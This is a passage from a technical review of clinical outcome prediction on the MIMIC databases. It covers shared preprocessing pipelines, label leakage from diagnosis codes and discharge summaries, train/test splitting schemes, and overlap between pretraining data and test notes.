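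### Shared pipelines and formats

The obvious remedy is for researchers to use the same preprocessing code. MIMIC-Extract converts MIMIC-III into hourly tables with predefined item groups, units and outlier limits. Its default cohort has 34,472 patients aged 15 or over and includes only each patient's first ICU stay, which must have lasted between 12 hours and 10 days. To predict mortality, Wang and colleagues use the first 24 hours of data and require at least 30 hours, leaving a six-hour gap between the last input and the earliest outcome. For in-hospital mortality, the AUROC was 0.856 with logistic regression, 0.867 with a random forest and 0.876 with a recurrent network.

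Researchers can change MIMIC-Extract's age and length-of-stay limits with a single setting, so naming the pipeline is not enough to identify a cohort. The pipeline also leaves users to handle the ages of patients over 89, which are recorded as 300. It omits notes and prescriptions, so a team testing a language model has to make its own decisions about the text.

Yet Another ICU Benchmark (YAIB) extends the idea to several databases. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) uses it to mark missing values, carry readings forward and fill the remaining gaps with training-set averages, so that data from test patients doesn't affect preprocessing. The study still had to choose which stays to include. It excluded those shorter than six hours or with measurement gaps of more than 12 hours, and limited MIMIC-III to 2001–2008 to avoid overlap with MIMIC-IV.

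The Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS) standardises the layout of the data but not its processing. Each event is a row with a patient, a time, a code and, where there is one, a number or a piece of text, so the same software can read records from different hospitals. MEDS does not specify which codes mean the same thing, so heart rate can still appear under two different codes.

The MEDS data standard does not define a prediction task. PyHealth, an open-source toolkit for training clinical models, includes an in-hospital mortality task for MEDS data that covers two very different forecasts. By default, the model sees every code from admission until discharge or death. With one setting changed, it sees only the first 48 hours, and the task excludes shorter stays. The task also needs an admission identifier that is not among the MEDS core fields, and it has no age filter because MEDS datasets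 do not all record births in the same way.

ACES, the Automatic Cohort Extraction System, fills part of this gap. A researcher writes a formal definition of the cohort, giving the starting event, the length of each time window and the events that exclude a patient, and the software finds the matching records. Two teams using the same definition and data should get the same patients, which would have prevented most of the guesswork in the 2017 study. They still have to agree on which codes stand for an ICU admission in each database and how to process the measurements afterwards. They also have to learn ACES's definition language, which Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) count as a disadvantage in *PyHealth 2.0*. A PyHealth task is a short piece of ordinary Python code, which anyone who knows Python can read and alter.

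### Why PyHealth's mortality scores are so low

PyHealth 2.0 should make results easier to compare, yet its own mortality results on MIMIC-III look alarming next to the 48-hour benchmark, where logistic regression reached 0.848. Wu, Fan and colleagues report these scores for six neural networks, four of which (StageNet, AdaCare, RETAIN and ConCare) were designed for health records:

| Model | AUROC | AUPRC | Accuracy | F1 | Loss |
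|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.578 | 0.138 | 0.897 | 0 | 0.334 |
| StageNet | 0.564 | 0.132 | 0.897 | 0 | 0.334 |
| AdaCare | 0.551 | 0.152 | 0.897 | 0 | 0.332 |
| RETAIN | 0.549 | 0.118 | 0.897 | 0 | 0.342 |
| Transformer | 0.542 | 0.127 | 0.824 | 0.115 | 1.501 |
| ConCare | 0.504 | 0.108 | 0.897 | 0 | 0.338 |

Five of the six models predict that every patient will survive, so they all have an F1 of zero and an accuracy of 0.897. This means that 10.3% of the test patients died, which is also the chance level for AUPRC. Assuming the loss is the usual cross-entropy (the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome), assigning every patient a risk of 10.3% would give a loss of 0.332. None of the models does noticeably better, and the transformer does far worse, probably because it memorised its training cases and then made confident but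 wrong predictions on new ones.

The main reason seems to be the label. PyHealth's older documentation defines mortality prediction as predicting from the current visit whether the patient will die in the *next* hospital visit. The current PyHealth task list still lists the MIMIC-III mortality task under "Next Visit". Wu, Fan and colleagues do not name the task behind their table, but the next-visit task is the standard one, and their example code for MIMIC-IV also takes the label from the following admission. RHealth, PyHealth's companion for R, describes its next-visit task as "predicting in-hospital mortality" and has a separate task with nearly the same name that uses laboratory results from the first 48 hours of the same admission.

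The inputs are also much weaker, because the standard MIMIC-III task uses codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs, without blood pressure, laboratory values or notes. For example, the model receives codes for a patient's pneumonia and antibiotic, and has to predict whether the patient will die in an admission that may begin two years later.

The next-visit label also shrinks the cohort, because a patient's last admission has no later one to supply the label. MIMIC-III has 58,976 admissions by 46,520 patients, which leaves at most 12,456 usable admissions before PyHealth excludes children and admissions with incomplete codes. The accuracies and F1 scores in the table are consistent with a test set of 958 admissions, 99 of them followed by an admission in which the patient died (859/958 = 0.8967). With so few deaths, chance could move an AUROC of 0.55 by about 0.06 in either direction, so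 the ranking of the six models is weak evidence of real differences between them.

The training setup worsened the results, though probably not by much. Wu, Fan and colleagues trained every model for 20 passes through the data with default settings, no tuning and no pretraining, to show how the toolkit performs out of the box. The same settings gave AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.75 for mortality on MIMIC-IV, which has many more admissions to train on, so they can't fully explain the poor results.

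RePrompT, a more elaborate method that also predicts death in the next visit, reached 0.646 on MIMIC-III. If that is about the best score possible on this task, the change of task explains roughly 0.20 of the gap between 0.85 and 0.58, and the smaller training set, bare codes and default settings explain the remaining 0.07. These figures are only rough estimates because the two cohorts differ.

PyHealth's readmission scores on MIMIC-III, from 0.53 to 0.56, have a similar explanation. The PyHealth code counts a return within 15 days by default, where most papers use 30. Like RePrompt, it drops patients with only one admission. It also drops each patient's last admission, so the task is only to predict whether a patient who did return came back within 15 days. This excludes patients who died during the first of the two admissions, without an explicit rule for deaths. Each admission used as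 a case must also have at least one diagnosis, one procedure and one drug. If the second of a patient's three admissions has no procedure code, it still counts as a return after the first but is not used as a case itself.

None of this is an error in PyHealth, and its developers deserve credit for letting readers find it out. Researchers in the 2017 study had to guess at rules like these. But copying 0.58 into a table as the neural-network baseline for "mortality on MIMIC-III" would make almost any language model look impressive.

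### The case against a single pipeline

A shared pipeline passes its errors on to every study that uses it. While outlier detection was off in the public code for the 48-hour benchmark, every model trained with that code received the same impossible values, and a method could have gained a point or two by ignoring typing errors well. MIMIC-Extract's 10-day limit removes long stays, in which some of the hardest decisions arise. SurvBench describes its own defaults as "not neutral". On MIMIC-IV, 94.3% of its training cases end without a recorded death, partly because it does not count deaths after 10 days.

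Subedar and colleagues applied eleven filters one at a time to ICU data, trained the same random forest each time, and compared its errors with those of a model trained on unfiltered data. They report that the same filter could make a long ICU stay easier to predict and death harder to predict. No single set of filters is therefore right for both tasks. They also argue that publishing the code is not enough, because it shows what a team did to the data but not why that was medically sensible.

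Private pipelines contain mistakes too, but other researchers can't find them. Wang and colleagues could point out the missing outlier step in the 48-hour benchmark because its code was public and included a note about the omission. Some rule probably removed hospital deaths from several of the 28 earlier studies, but readers can still only guess what it was. A mistake in shared code also affects every model in the comparison, so it often distorts the ranking less than a difference between two private cohorts would.

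This reply is partly convincing, but it depends on someone correcting the shared code once they find the mistake. Researchers have a reason not to, because a team that fixes the outliers can no longer compare its score with the published ones. A practical solution is to run every model twice, once with the unchanged defaults and once with the correction, and report both results. The extra run is inexpensive for logistic regression or boosted trees, but it doubles the computing bill for a large language model, which may be why few comparisons include it.

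## Label leakage: inputs written after the prediction time

Label leakage is the use of inputs that staff created after the prediction time and that reveal the outcome. In MIMIC it comes mainly from diagnosis codes and discharge summaries. A hospital would not have the leaked inputs at the prediction time, so it could not reproduce a score that depends on them, even if the study defined its label carefully, cleaned its measurements and published its code.

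### One admission, entry by entry

Suppose a 71-year-old man with diabetes enters the ICU with a cough and a fever, and a model has to predict at hour 48 whether he will die in hospital. His heart stops at hour 80 and doctors restart it. At hour 90 his family agrees to comfort care, and he dies at hour 96.

| Entry | What it describes | When it entered the record | Available at hour 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
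| Diabetes code from an earlier admission | long-standing diabetes | two years earlier | yes |
| Admission note | cough, fever, diabetes | hour 2 | yes |
| Lactate of 5.1 | blood drawn at hour 30 | hour 31 | yes |
| Nursing note | family asks about comfort care at hour 44 | hour 45 | yes |
| Lactate of 7.3 | blood drawn at hour 47 | hour 49 | no |
| Comfort-measures-only order | decision at hour 90 | hour 90 | no |
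| Discharge summary | the whole stay | the day after he died | no |
| ICD codes for diabetes, pneumonia, septic shock, cardiac arrest and palliative care | the whole stay | a week after he died | no |

If the prediction time is hour 48, a lactate result that a doctor could have read by then is a legitimate input and a strong predictor of death. A result from blood drawn before hour 48 but reported afterwards is easy to include by mistake. To exclude it, researchers have to filter on the time an entry was stored rather than the time the blood was drawn. Many MIMIC tables contain both times.

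The nursing note passes this test too, although it shows that the family is already thinking about his death. Davis, Matheny and colleagues (2023) argue in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* that the usual advice, a "no time machine rule", is too simple for clinical predictions. An input can be recorded early enough to use and still contain only what the staff already know.

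Leakage is also different from testing a model on patients who were in its training data. If this man's earlier admission was used in training, the model's prediction might be based partly on that admission. A patient-level split prevents that, but it doesn't remove the cardiac arrest code from his test record.

The label can leak even when no single entry looks suspicious. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024) describes a common case in which researchers cut off the records of positive patients at the event but keep the full admission for everyone else. The length of the record then helps to reveal the label, as do events typical of the days before discharge, such as coming off a ventilator. PyHealth's mortality task for MEDS data removes the discharge and death events, which would reveal the label directly. But its default window runs to the end of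 the stay, so it would keep any code recorded for a comfort-care order.

A little arithmetic shows how much damage one leaked entry can do. Suppose it appears for a share a of the patients who die and for none of the survivors, and the model ranks the other deaths as well as before, with an AUROC of A. The new AUROC is

a + (1 − a) × A

If the entry appears for 60% of deaths, a model with an AUROC of 0.85 rises to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.94.

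### Predicting death from codes alone

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, measured how far ICD codes could take a mortality model with no other help. They used 422,534 admissions by 180,640 MIMIC-IV patients and left out vital signs, laboratory results and drugs. They converted the newer ICD-10 codes to ICD-9, dropped very rare codes and codes that largely duplicated others, and made sure that no training patient appeared in the test set. About 2% of admissions ended in death. (The paper gives 8,573 deaths in one place and 8,417 in another, a difference too small to matter here.)

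Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976 (95% interval 0.973–0.980), XGBoost 0.973 (0.968–0.977) and a random forest 0.971 (0.967–0.974). Gupta and colleagues' tEHR, which was limited to information the hospital had before the admission began, reached 0.932 on MIMIC-IV. The logistic regression scored higher, even though it used no blood pressure readings, because its inputs included codes describing how the stay ended.

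The odds ratios show where the score came from. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of death change when a code is present and the other codes stay the same. These are the eight largest:

| Code | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Subdural haemorrhage with deep coma | 390 | 29–5,284 |
| Cardiac arrest | 220 | 160–302 |
| Brain death | 113 | 13–948 |
| Encounter for palliative care | 98 | 83–116 |
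| Transient visual loss | 96 | 46–203 |
| Kidney sclerosis, unspecified | 70 | 44–111 |
| Unspecified intracranial haemorrhage | 60 | 33–107 |
| Acute maxillary sinusitis | 37 | 12–112 |

Brain death ranks only third even though it is a form of death, presumably because the code is rare and overlaps with others on the list. Sinusitis is rarely fatal, and Ramadan and colleagues explain entries like it as rare diagnoses that happened to be more common among the patients who died. The tree-based models relied on more frequent codes. The random forest ranked palliative care first and do-not-resuscitate status second, while XGBoost ranked do-not-resuscitate status first and acute respiratory failure second.

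XGBoost also ranked a superficial injury of the cornea 17th. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that a clinician who has time to document a scratched cornea probably has a stable patient. But the code could also mark a sicker patient, since sedated patients on ventilators often get these injuries. XGBoost's importance measure does not show whether a code raises or lowers the risk. Either way, the model would be learning from how the stay went.

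### How common the practice is

Ramadan and colleagues also searched Google Scholar in November 2024 for prediction studies on MIMIC and worked down the list by citations per year until they had 100, half on MIMIC-III and half on MIMIC-IV. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome within the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used ICD codes as inputs, despite warnings against this in the documentation of both databases.

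The 40% figure comes from highly cited papers and may not hold for others. It also measures only how many studies used codes, not how much the codes improved each study's results. A model with a single yes-or-no input for diabetes would presumably count the same as one with the full list of codes.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based in-hospital mortality prediction using long-term sequential data*, still predict death during the current hospitalisation from the codes of earlier ICU admissions and of the current one. Their best AUROCs were 0.95 on MIMIC-IV and, in external tests, 0.858 on MIMIC-III and 0.802 on eICU, a database from 208 US hospitals. They discuss several limitations, but not when the codes were written. External tests cannot expose leakage if the other hospitals also assign their codes after the prediction time.

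*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (2025), a study of how data change over the years, also predicts in-hospital death from each admission's diagnosis and procedure codes. ClinicalBench, which compares language models with conventional ones, includes diagnosis codes among its inputs as well.

### Were the chronic diagnoses not known already?

The case against same-admission codes has five steps:

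1. A forecast can use only what is in the record at the prediction time.
2. A forecast of death in hospital has to come before the patient dies or goes home.
3. Coders assign an admission's ICD codes after the patient has died or gone home, and MIMIC keeps only the final list, without times.
4. So none of an admission's ICD codes is available for a forecast about that admission.
5. Some of these codes record the death itself or events shortly before it, so a model that uses them will score higher in a study than it could in a hospital.

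The obvious objection to the fourth step is that it is true of codes but not of the facts behind them. The man in the example had diabetes long before he arrived, his admission note mentions it, and a doctor at hour 48 would certainly have considered it. On this view, a model should not have to ignore his diabetes just because a coder entered "250" only after his death.

Ramadan and colleagues largely concede this. They accept that chronic conditions carried over from earlier visits can safely be assumed known, and that staff learn of a broken limb or a burn soon after arrival. But they reply that MIMIC does not show which codes on the final list were for conditions known early. A researcher could pick out the chronic ones by hand, but doctors sometimes discover a chronic disease during the stay. For example, a blood test on day five may reveal a chronic kidney disease that nobody knew about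 on day two.

A less obvious problem with chronic codes is that their presence depends on the coder as well as the patient. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (2025) notes that coding varies by type of admission. Codes for emergency patients may cover only the complaint that brought them in, while those for inpatients may include unrelated chronic diseases. A missing diabetes code can therefore mean either that the patient does not have diabetes or that the coder had no reason to record it, and whether the coder had a reason may depend on how the stay went.

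Some hospital data include a flag for conditions present on admission. As Ramadan and colleagues point out, coders add this flag after they have assigned the codes, so it records a later judgement about what was present. A tumour found on day four can be flagged as present on admission, even though the diagnosis was not available to a model making predictions at that time. *Using structured pathology data to predict hospital-wide mortality at admission* (2020) relies on this flag to keep only the diagnoses recognised at admission, and finds that individual codes predict death better than two established summary scores. The study also excludes codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders.

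The objection probably holds for some of the 37 studies, but it is wrong about any model that uses the whole list. It is hard to be more exact because Ramadan and colleagues did not train a model on chronic codes alone, which would have shown how much of the 0.976 comes from long-standing illness and how much from codes like cardiac arrest.

Researchers can take diagnoses from earlier admissions, whose dates show that they came before the prediction time. Researchers still need to check that nobody edited the codes later in a dispute with an insurer, and patients on their first visit will have no diagnoses at all. The admission note is another source of diagnoses. Ramadan and colleagues also recommend that papers state where each type of input came from and when it became available.

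### The same summary can be fair or unfair

Label leakage also occurs in clinical notes, where it is easier to see. The discharge summary of a patient who died might end with "Discharge disposition: expired". If a language model reads this line and answers "died", it has shown only reading comprehension. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge "inherent temporal leakage" in their mortality test on discharge summaries and describe the task as document classification.

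The discharge summary is a fair input for predicting readmission or death within 30 days of discharge, provided it was finished by the prediction time. It describes a stay that is already over, and a doctor making the same prediction would consult it. But as Huang and colleagues noted for ClinicalBERT, doctors may write the summary after the patient has left. If a patient dies at home on the second day after discharge and the doctor completes the summary on the third, the death may influence the text even if the text never mentions it.

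Deleting the words that state the outcome does not make a summary a fair input for predicting death in hospital. In *From Sentiment to Signal*, Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026) consider language about comfort care, limits on treatment and family meetings the main way outcomes leak into notes. Such language follows from a decision that staff have already made. A summary with "expired" removed could still describe a family meeting, a morphine infusion and a chaplain's visit.

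Martin-Loeches and Cai want researchers to verify that every note was written before the prediction time, and to report results that exclude the last 24 and 48 hours of each admission. They admit that this exclusion is crude. For patients who die, useful warnings are most likely to appear in the notes during the last two days, so excluding that period removes real signal along with the leakage. The exclusion also works only as a check, because a hospital doesn't know in advance when an admission will end.

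### Admission notes cut from discharge summaries

One fix is to keep only the parts of a discharge summary that describe the patient on arrival. van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration*, split MIMIC-III discharge summaries at their headings. They kept the chief complaint, present illness, medical history, medications on admission, allergies, physical examination, family history and social history, and deleted everything else, including the hospital course. Doctors checked the choice of sections.

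This gave 48,745 notes averaging about 400 words, 5,136 of them (10.5%) from patients who died. Some of the retained sections still contained phrases such as "patient deceased", so the team added a filter for those. They divided the notes by patient, with 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The AUROCs for death in hospital were:

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.755 |
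| Bag of words | 0.792 |
| Word embeddings | 0.799 |
| BERT | 0.811 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.822 |
| BioBERT | 0.826 |
| CORe | 0.840 |
| DischargeBERT | 0.845 |

CORe, the team's own model, starts from BioBERT, which was pretrained on biomedical articles. It is trained further on pairs of short passages, one from the admission part of a document and one from the discharge part, to predict whether both belong to the same patient. This teaches it which outcomes tend to follow which symptoms. DischargeBERT scored slightly higher, but its pretraining text had included the test patients' full discharge summaries.

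These scores are well below what models get from full summaries, as they should be, but the notes may still contain hindsight. In *Revisiting Clinical Outcome Prediction for MIMIC-IV*, Röhr, Figueroa and colleagues (2024) built a successor, COP-IV, from the same sections of MIMIC-IV summaries. It has 59,056 notes for ICU patients and 269,573 for emergency patients. When they applied a filter like the earlier one and trained a PubMedBERT encoder to predict death, its scores were suspiciously high. They found other wording in the notes that revealed the death, such as "cessation" and "passed". They dropped the mortality task because they could not be sure of catching every such phrase.

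COP-IV therefore has no mortality score to compare with CORe's 0.840. On the remaining tasks, PubMedBERT was the best of five encoders, with an AUROC of 0.718 for length of ICU stay and 0.943 for a new task, predicting which unit an emergency patient would go to first.

A word filter fails because it also removes notes in which the word does not refer to the patient's death. The sample note that Röhr and colleagues print, for example, describes the patient's father as "deceased" under family history, so a filter for that word would remove it. A filter for "passed" would remove notes about patients who had passed a kidney stone. A filter for exact phrases avoids these mistakes but misses any wording its designers did not anticipate.

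A few missed phrases matter when models have similar scores. By the formula above, if 3% of the deaths in the MIMIC-III notes were still recognisable, a model that detected them would improve from 0.840 to 0.845, which is the whole gap between CORe and DischargeBERT. There is no evidence that this happened, and every model received the same notes, but larger models may be better at detecting such phrases.

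Explicit mentions are also only part of the problem, because a doctor who knew how the stay ended wrote or at least revised these sections. The history of the present illness may emphasize a symptom that seemed minor on the first evening but turned out to matter. The medical history may include a disease discovered during the stay, and the physical examination section sometimes includes a second examination from the day of discharge. Much of the text is probably copied from the original admission note, in which case the hindsight is slight. A direct test would compare the cut-down summaries with the notes that doctors wrote for the same patients on the day of admission.

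### Notes from the first hours

A cleaner fix is to use only notes from the first 24 or 48 hours of the stay, which is possible on MIMIC-III but not on MIMIC-IV. Zhu and colleagues used notes from the first 24 hours, and their best model reached an AUROC of 0.908 for in-hospital death, compared with 0.979 on MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. Leakage would produce a gap in this direction, but the two tests used different patients, so the gap doesn't measure the leakage.

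Early notes can still have the wrong timestamp. A doctor may start a note at hour 20 and sign it at hour 30, after adding a result that arrived in between, so a 24-hour cutoff should use the signing time. Copying causes the reverse error by making old information look new. Martin-Loeches and Cai cite an audit in which 92.7% of junior doctors' progress notes contained copied text. This is not leakage, but it may give the model an outdated description of the patient.

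### Death after discharge as the outcome

The remaining way to avoid leakage is to keep the whole discharge summary and predict an outcome that occurs after discharge. *LCD benchmark* (Yoon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses MIMIC-IV discharge summaries to predict whether a patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. It includes admissions with an ICU stay and excludes patients who died in hospital or were discharged to a hospice. The label is based on the number of whole days between the discharge date and the date of death. The resulting 49,832 summaries have a median length of 1,687 words and are split by patient. About 3.5% of the test cases are positive.

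The scores look much lower than the AUROCs above because the main measure is F1. Flagging every patient would give an F1 of about 0.07. A model using counts of single words and word pairs scored 0.272, a convolutional network 0.289, and the best version of a transformer that reads the summary in chunks 0.278. Among models prompted without training, Mixtral scored 0.205 and GPT-4 about 0.32, the highest score in the comparison.

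This design keeps the text that admission notes omit. Yoon and colleagues found that the hospital course and important test results often appeared among the chunks that most influenced the chunk-reading transformer. Both are legitimate inputs here, though not for predicting death in hospital.

Some of the benchmark's inputs still reveal decisions that staff have already made. Three of the models (the convolutional network, the chunk-reading transformer and Mixtral) correctly flagged the same 29 deaths. All 29 summaries mentioned comfort care or an order not to resuscitate or intubate. The hospice exclusion had missed some of these patients because they went home with hospice care or to a nursing facility, and the discharge field did not list them under "hospice". These mentions are not leakage, unlike a palliative care code in a forecast of hospital death, because the doctors wrote them while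 the patients were still alive. But a forecast that repeats what doctors have just written is of little use to them.

The same three models also agreed on 18 false alarms, and 13 of those summaries mentioned comfort care as well. Three of the 18 patients have no recorded date of death, although the physician who reviewed their summaries thought they were too ill to have lived long. They may have died outside Massachusetts, where the state registry would not have recorded their deaths. If so, the models' predictions for these patients were correct and only appeared to be false alarms because of labeling errors.

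Some hindsight could also remain in the summaries of patients who died within a day or two of discharge, because Yoon and colleagues count the 30 days from the discharge date and do not describe checking when each summary was finished. Zhan and colleagues started their 90-day forecast only once the summary was available. Doing the same in the LCD benchmark would remove a few of its earliest deaths, which are probably the easiest to predict.

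## Splits, pretraining overlap and test-set size

Researchers train a model on one part of the data and test it on a held-out part, which may consist of new admissions, new patients, patients from a later period or patients from another hospital. A model that does well on new admissions may do worse on new patients, and worse still on patients from another hospital. A language model may also have been pretrained on the test patients' notes before researchers split the data.

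### One patient with three admissions

Suppose a woman with heart failure leaves hospital on 10 May, returns on 22 May, leaves on 30 May, returns on 16 June and goes home for good on 25 June. The 30-day readmission label is yes for her first two admissions and no for the third. Here is where each kind of split might put them:

| Split | First admission | Second admission | Third admission |
|---|---|---|---|
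| By admission | training | test | training |
| By patient | test | test | test |
| By date, cut at 1 June | training | training | test |
| By hospital | training | training | training |

An admission-level split can put a patient's first and third admissions in the training data and her second in the test set. A model can then correctly predict readmission after the second without judging how ill she is. Her notes repeat the same history and drugs, which the training data paired with a "yes" label for readmission after the first admission. The notes for the third may begin "discharged 17 days ago", which reveals the label for the second. Mortality labels leak in a similar way, since a patient with a later admission must have survived the earlier ones.

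Splitting admissions at random often puts the same patient in both the training and test sets. If 80% of admissions go into training, a test admission from a patient with three admissions has a 1 − 0.2² = 96% chance of having at least one of the other two in the training data. Splitting by patient prevents this overlap. Purushotham and colleagues prevented it by keeping only each patient's first admission.

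Splitting by date can still put the same patient in both the training and test sets, if the patient was admitted before and after the cutoff. Most teams would remove these patients from the test set. Keeping them can be reasonable, because a hospital would also use its model on returning patients whose earlier stays were in the training data, but the score then no longer measures performance on new patients alone.

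### The benchmark's fixed test set

For the 48-hour benchmark, Harutyunyan and colleagues fixed a test set of 5,070 patients (15% of their cohort), who had 6,328 ICU stays. The mortality task's extra exclusions leave 17,903 stays for training and 3,236 for testing. Teams that use this split unchanged test on the same patients, so their scores can be compared directly.

Some papers cite the benchmark's split but use a different one. In *PathCare*, Sui, Gu and colleagues (2025) divided MIMIC-III into 80% for training, 15% for validation and 5% for testing, and wrote that they chose these shares to "strictly align" with the benchmark. But the benchmark uses 15% of its data for testing. The *PathCare* test set has 1,006 cases, less than a third of the benchmark's 3,236.

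The labels are also unclear, because Sui and colleagues give positive rates of about 12% for mortality and 16% for readmission in their text but list 312 positive cases out of 1,006 (31%) for both in their data table. PathCare's mortality AUROC of 0.856 therefore can't be compared with the benchmark's LSTM scores, although Sui and colleagues say the split allows such comparisons.

### Splitting by date

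A calendar split is closer to real use because a hospital trains a model on past patients and uses it on future ones. MIMIC makes such a split difficult because it shifts each patient's dates separately. The public MIMIC-III data allow only a rough split by period, based on which of two bedside software systems was in use.

*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* got round this by obtaining the true years under a special data agreement.

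A 2019 study of ICU mortality prediction, using records from 2002 to 2012, found that a model's AUROC could fall by as much as 0.29 on newer records when its inputs were raw database items. Grouping the items by hand into clinical concepts cut the largest loss to 0.06. The change of bedside software in 2008 probably explains much of the difference between these losses, since a model trained on the old code for heart rate would receive no heart rate data from the newer records.

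MIMIC-IV's three-year date groups allow an approximate calendar split. To train on care up to 2013 and test on later care, a team could put an admission dated to 2010–2012 in the training set but would have to leave out one dated to 2012–2014, which could belong in either set.

Ramadan and colleagues, who predicted death from diagnosis codes, split MIMIC-IV 70/10/20 "by the date of admission" and removed patients with admissions in the training set from the validation and test sets. They don't say whether they used the shifted dates or the year groups. If they sorted by shifted date, the order of patients was random and the split was in effect an ordinary patient-level one. This would not undermine their finding about leakage, which doesn't depend on when admissions occurred, but it would mean that they did not test on later care.

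### The same patients in both databases

MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV overlap from 2008 to 2012, so if a model is trained on MIMIC-III and tested on MIMIC-IV to measure its performance on later patients, some test patients and their labels may have been in the training data. PhysioNet offers a subset of MIMIC-III that contains only patients who are not in MIMIC-IV.

Grundmann, Papaioannou and colleagues (2024), in *Data Drift in Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes*, matched admissions across MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV by diagnoses, procedures, length of stay and the time of day of admission, which date shifting leaves unchanged. After excluding PhysioNet's subset, they found 99.37% of the remaining MIMIC-III admissions in MIMIC-IV.

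They then fine-tuned two encoders on MIMIC-III admission notes and tested them on both databases. These are the AUROCs for death in hospital:

| Test admissions | Death rate | CORe | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III test set | 10.4% | 0.831 | 0.825 |
| MIMIC-III test admissions found in MIMIC-IV | 9.1% | 0.828 | 0.824 |
| MIMIC-IV, all ICU admissions | 9.4% | 0.843 | 0.862 |
| MIMIC-IV, ICU admissions not in MIMIC-III | 9.6% | 0.828 | 0.842 |
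| MIMIC-IV, admissions without intensive care | 0.7% | 0.848 | 0.847 |

On ICU admissions that were not in MIMIC-III, CORe's score hardly changed and PubMedBERT's rose. Grundmann and colleagues suggest that the link between clinical features and how they are recorded is more stable in text than in measurement data. A doctor may well write "low blood pressure" whichever software the unit uses. But in the 2019 study, grouping the raw items removed most of the loss in performance, so a language model's advantage over time may depend on how carefully researchers prepared the baseline's inputs.

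The row for all ICU admissions includes notes from the training set, and its scores are 0.015 and 0.020 higher than those in the row without MIMIC-III admissions. These differences give a rough idea of how much overlap can inflate a score, though the two rows also cover different years, which could account for some of the gap. The effect on the overlapping patients could be larger, because the first row mixes them with new ones.

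The models may look more robust than they are, for two reasons. Grundmann and colleagues describe removing shared admissions, not every admission of a shared patient, so someone treated in 2010 and again in 2015 could still be in both the training and test data. Röhr and colleagues also found wording in MIMIC-IV admission notes that revealed deaths, and Grundmann and colleagues took the text of their notes from the same sections, so it may contain similar wording.

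The second row comes close to a fair test of the new de-identification format, because it covers many of the same admissions with underscores instead of labelled tags. The mortality scores barely changed. A third model, ProtoPatient, predicts diagnoses by comparing passages in a note with learned examples, and its score dropped from 0.861 to 0.794. Grundmann and colleagues suspect that it had learned to rely on MIMIC-III's tags.

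CORe had a higher AUROC for patients outside intensive care than on the MIMIC-III test set, but its precision fell from 37% to 6.7%, meaning that only 6.7% of the patients it predicted would die did. Precision fell mainly because death is about 14 times rarer among these patients.

### Other hospitals

Testing at another hospital is the strictest of the four splits, because the patients, staff, equipment and recording habits all change. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2023), in *Generalisability of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, reviewed 355 studies that used machine learning to predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 39 (11%) tested their models at a hospital that had not supplied training data. Of the 214 studies that predicted death, 14 (6.5%) did so.

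On average, AUROC was 0.037 lower at the new hospital (95% interval 0.017–0.064). It fell by more than 0.05 in 38.6% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 9.1%. The largest fall was 0.32 and the largest rise was 0.14. The most likely explanation for a rise is that the new hospital's patients were easier to rank, not that the model improved.

Rockenschaub and colleagues excluded models that process free text, so their average may not apply to language models. The evidence also comes from few places, since 31 of the 39 studies used MIMIC or eICU, a US multi-hospital database, and 12 of those used no other data.

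MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same hospital, so neither can be used to test how a model trained on the other performs at a different hospital. Yan and colleagues reported external tests on both MIMIC-III and eICU, but only eICU contains data from other hospitals.

### What pretraining on the test notes could add

A patient-level split determines which labelled cases a model learns from, but it doesn't affect earlier pretraining. ClinicalBERT was pretrained on MIMIC-III notes, which may include notes about patients in a test set. Grundmann and colleagues left ClinicalBERT out of their comparison for this reason, but they included CORe, whose further training also used MIMIC-III notes. Using those notes is harmless only if they came from patients outside the test set.

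Pretraining uses text without outcome labels. The encoder learns to fill in missing words, and nobody tells it which patients died. But the text itself may contain the outcome, depending on the task:

| Outcome | Where the notes could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Death in hospital | the discharge summary of the same admission |
| Readmission | notes from the next admission |
| Death at home after discharge | usually nowhere, since the date comes from a death registry |

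To benefit from this, a model would have to retain the sentence, connect it with the test patient's input and use it in the prediction. A small encoder trained on two million notes probably retains few such details. A large generative model could retain more, especially if the same note appeared several times in its training data.

A more likely benefit is familiarity with the hospital's abbreviations, templates and writing habits. This helps at the Boston hospital, but some of the advantage would disappear elsewhere. A model would also learn most of these conventions from other Boston patients' notes, so a team could exclude the test patients from pretraining with little loss of performance.

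The admission-note results of van Aken and colleagues are mixed evidence on whether pretraining overlap raises scores. ClinicalBERT scored slightly below BioBERT, which was pretrained on biomedical articles, but DischargeBERT scored highest of all. Its advantage could come from the test patients' summaries in its pretraining data, or simply from pretraining on discharge summaries in general. Pretraining the same encoder with and without the test patients' notes would separate the two explanations.

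Pretraining overlap is harder to assess for general models such as GPT-4o, because outsiders don't know exactly what was in their training data. The MIMIC licence forbids public posting, but someone may have posted records anyway, and papers sometimes print excerpts. Tables are probably less exposed than notes. Each research team writes its own code to turn measurements into text, so an identical prompt is unlikely to exist elsewhere, whereas a discharge summary has the same wording in every copy.

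Researchers can test directly for memorised text by giving a model the first half of a note and checking whether it reproduces the second half word for word. They then repeat this with similar notes that the model can't have been trained on, because standard phrases are easy to guess. Exact reproduction would be strong evidence that the model was trained on the note, but failure would be weaker evidence that it wasn't, since training on a note can influence a model even if it can't reproduce the text.

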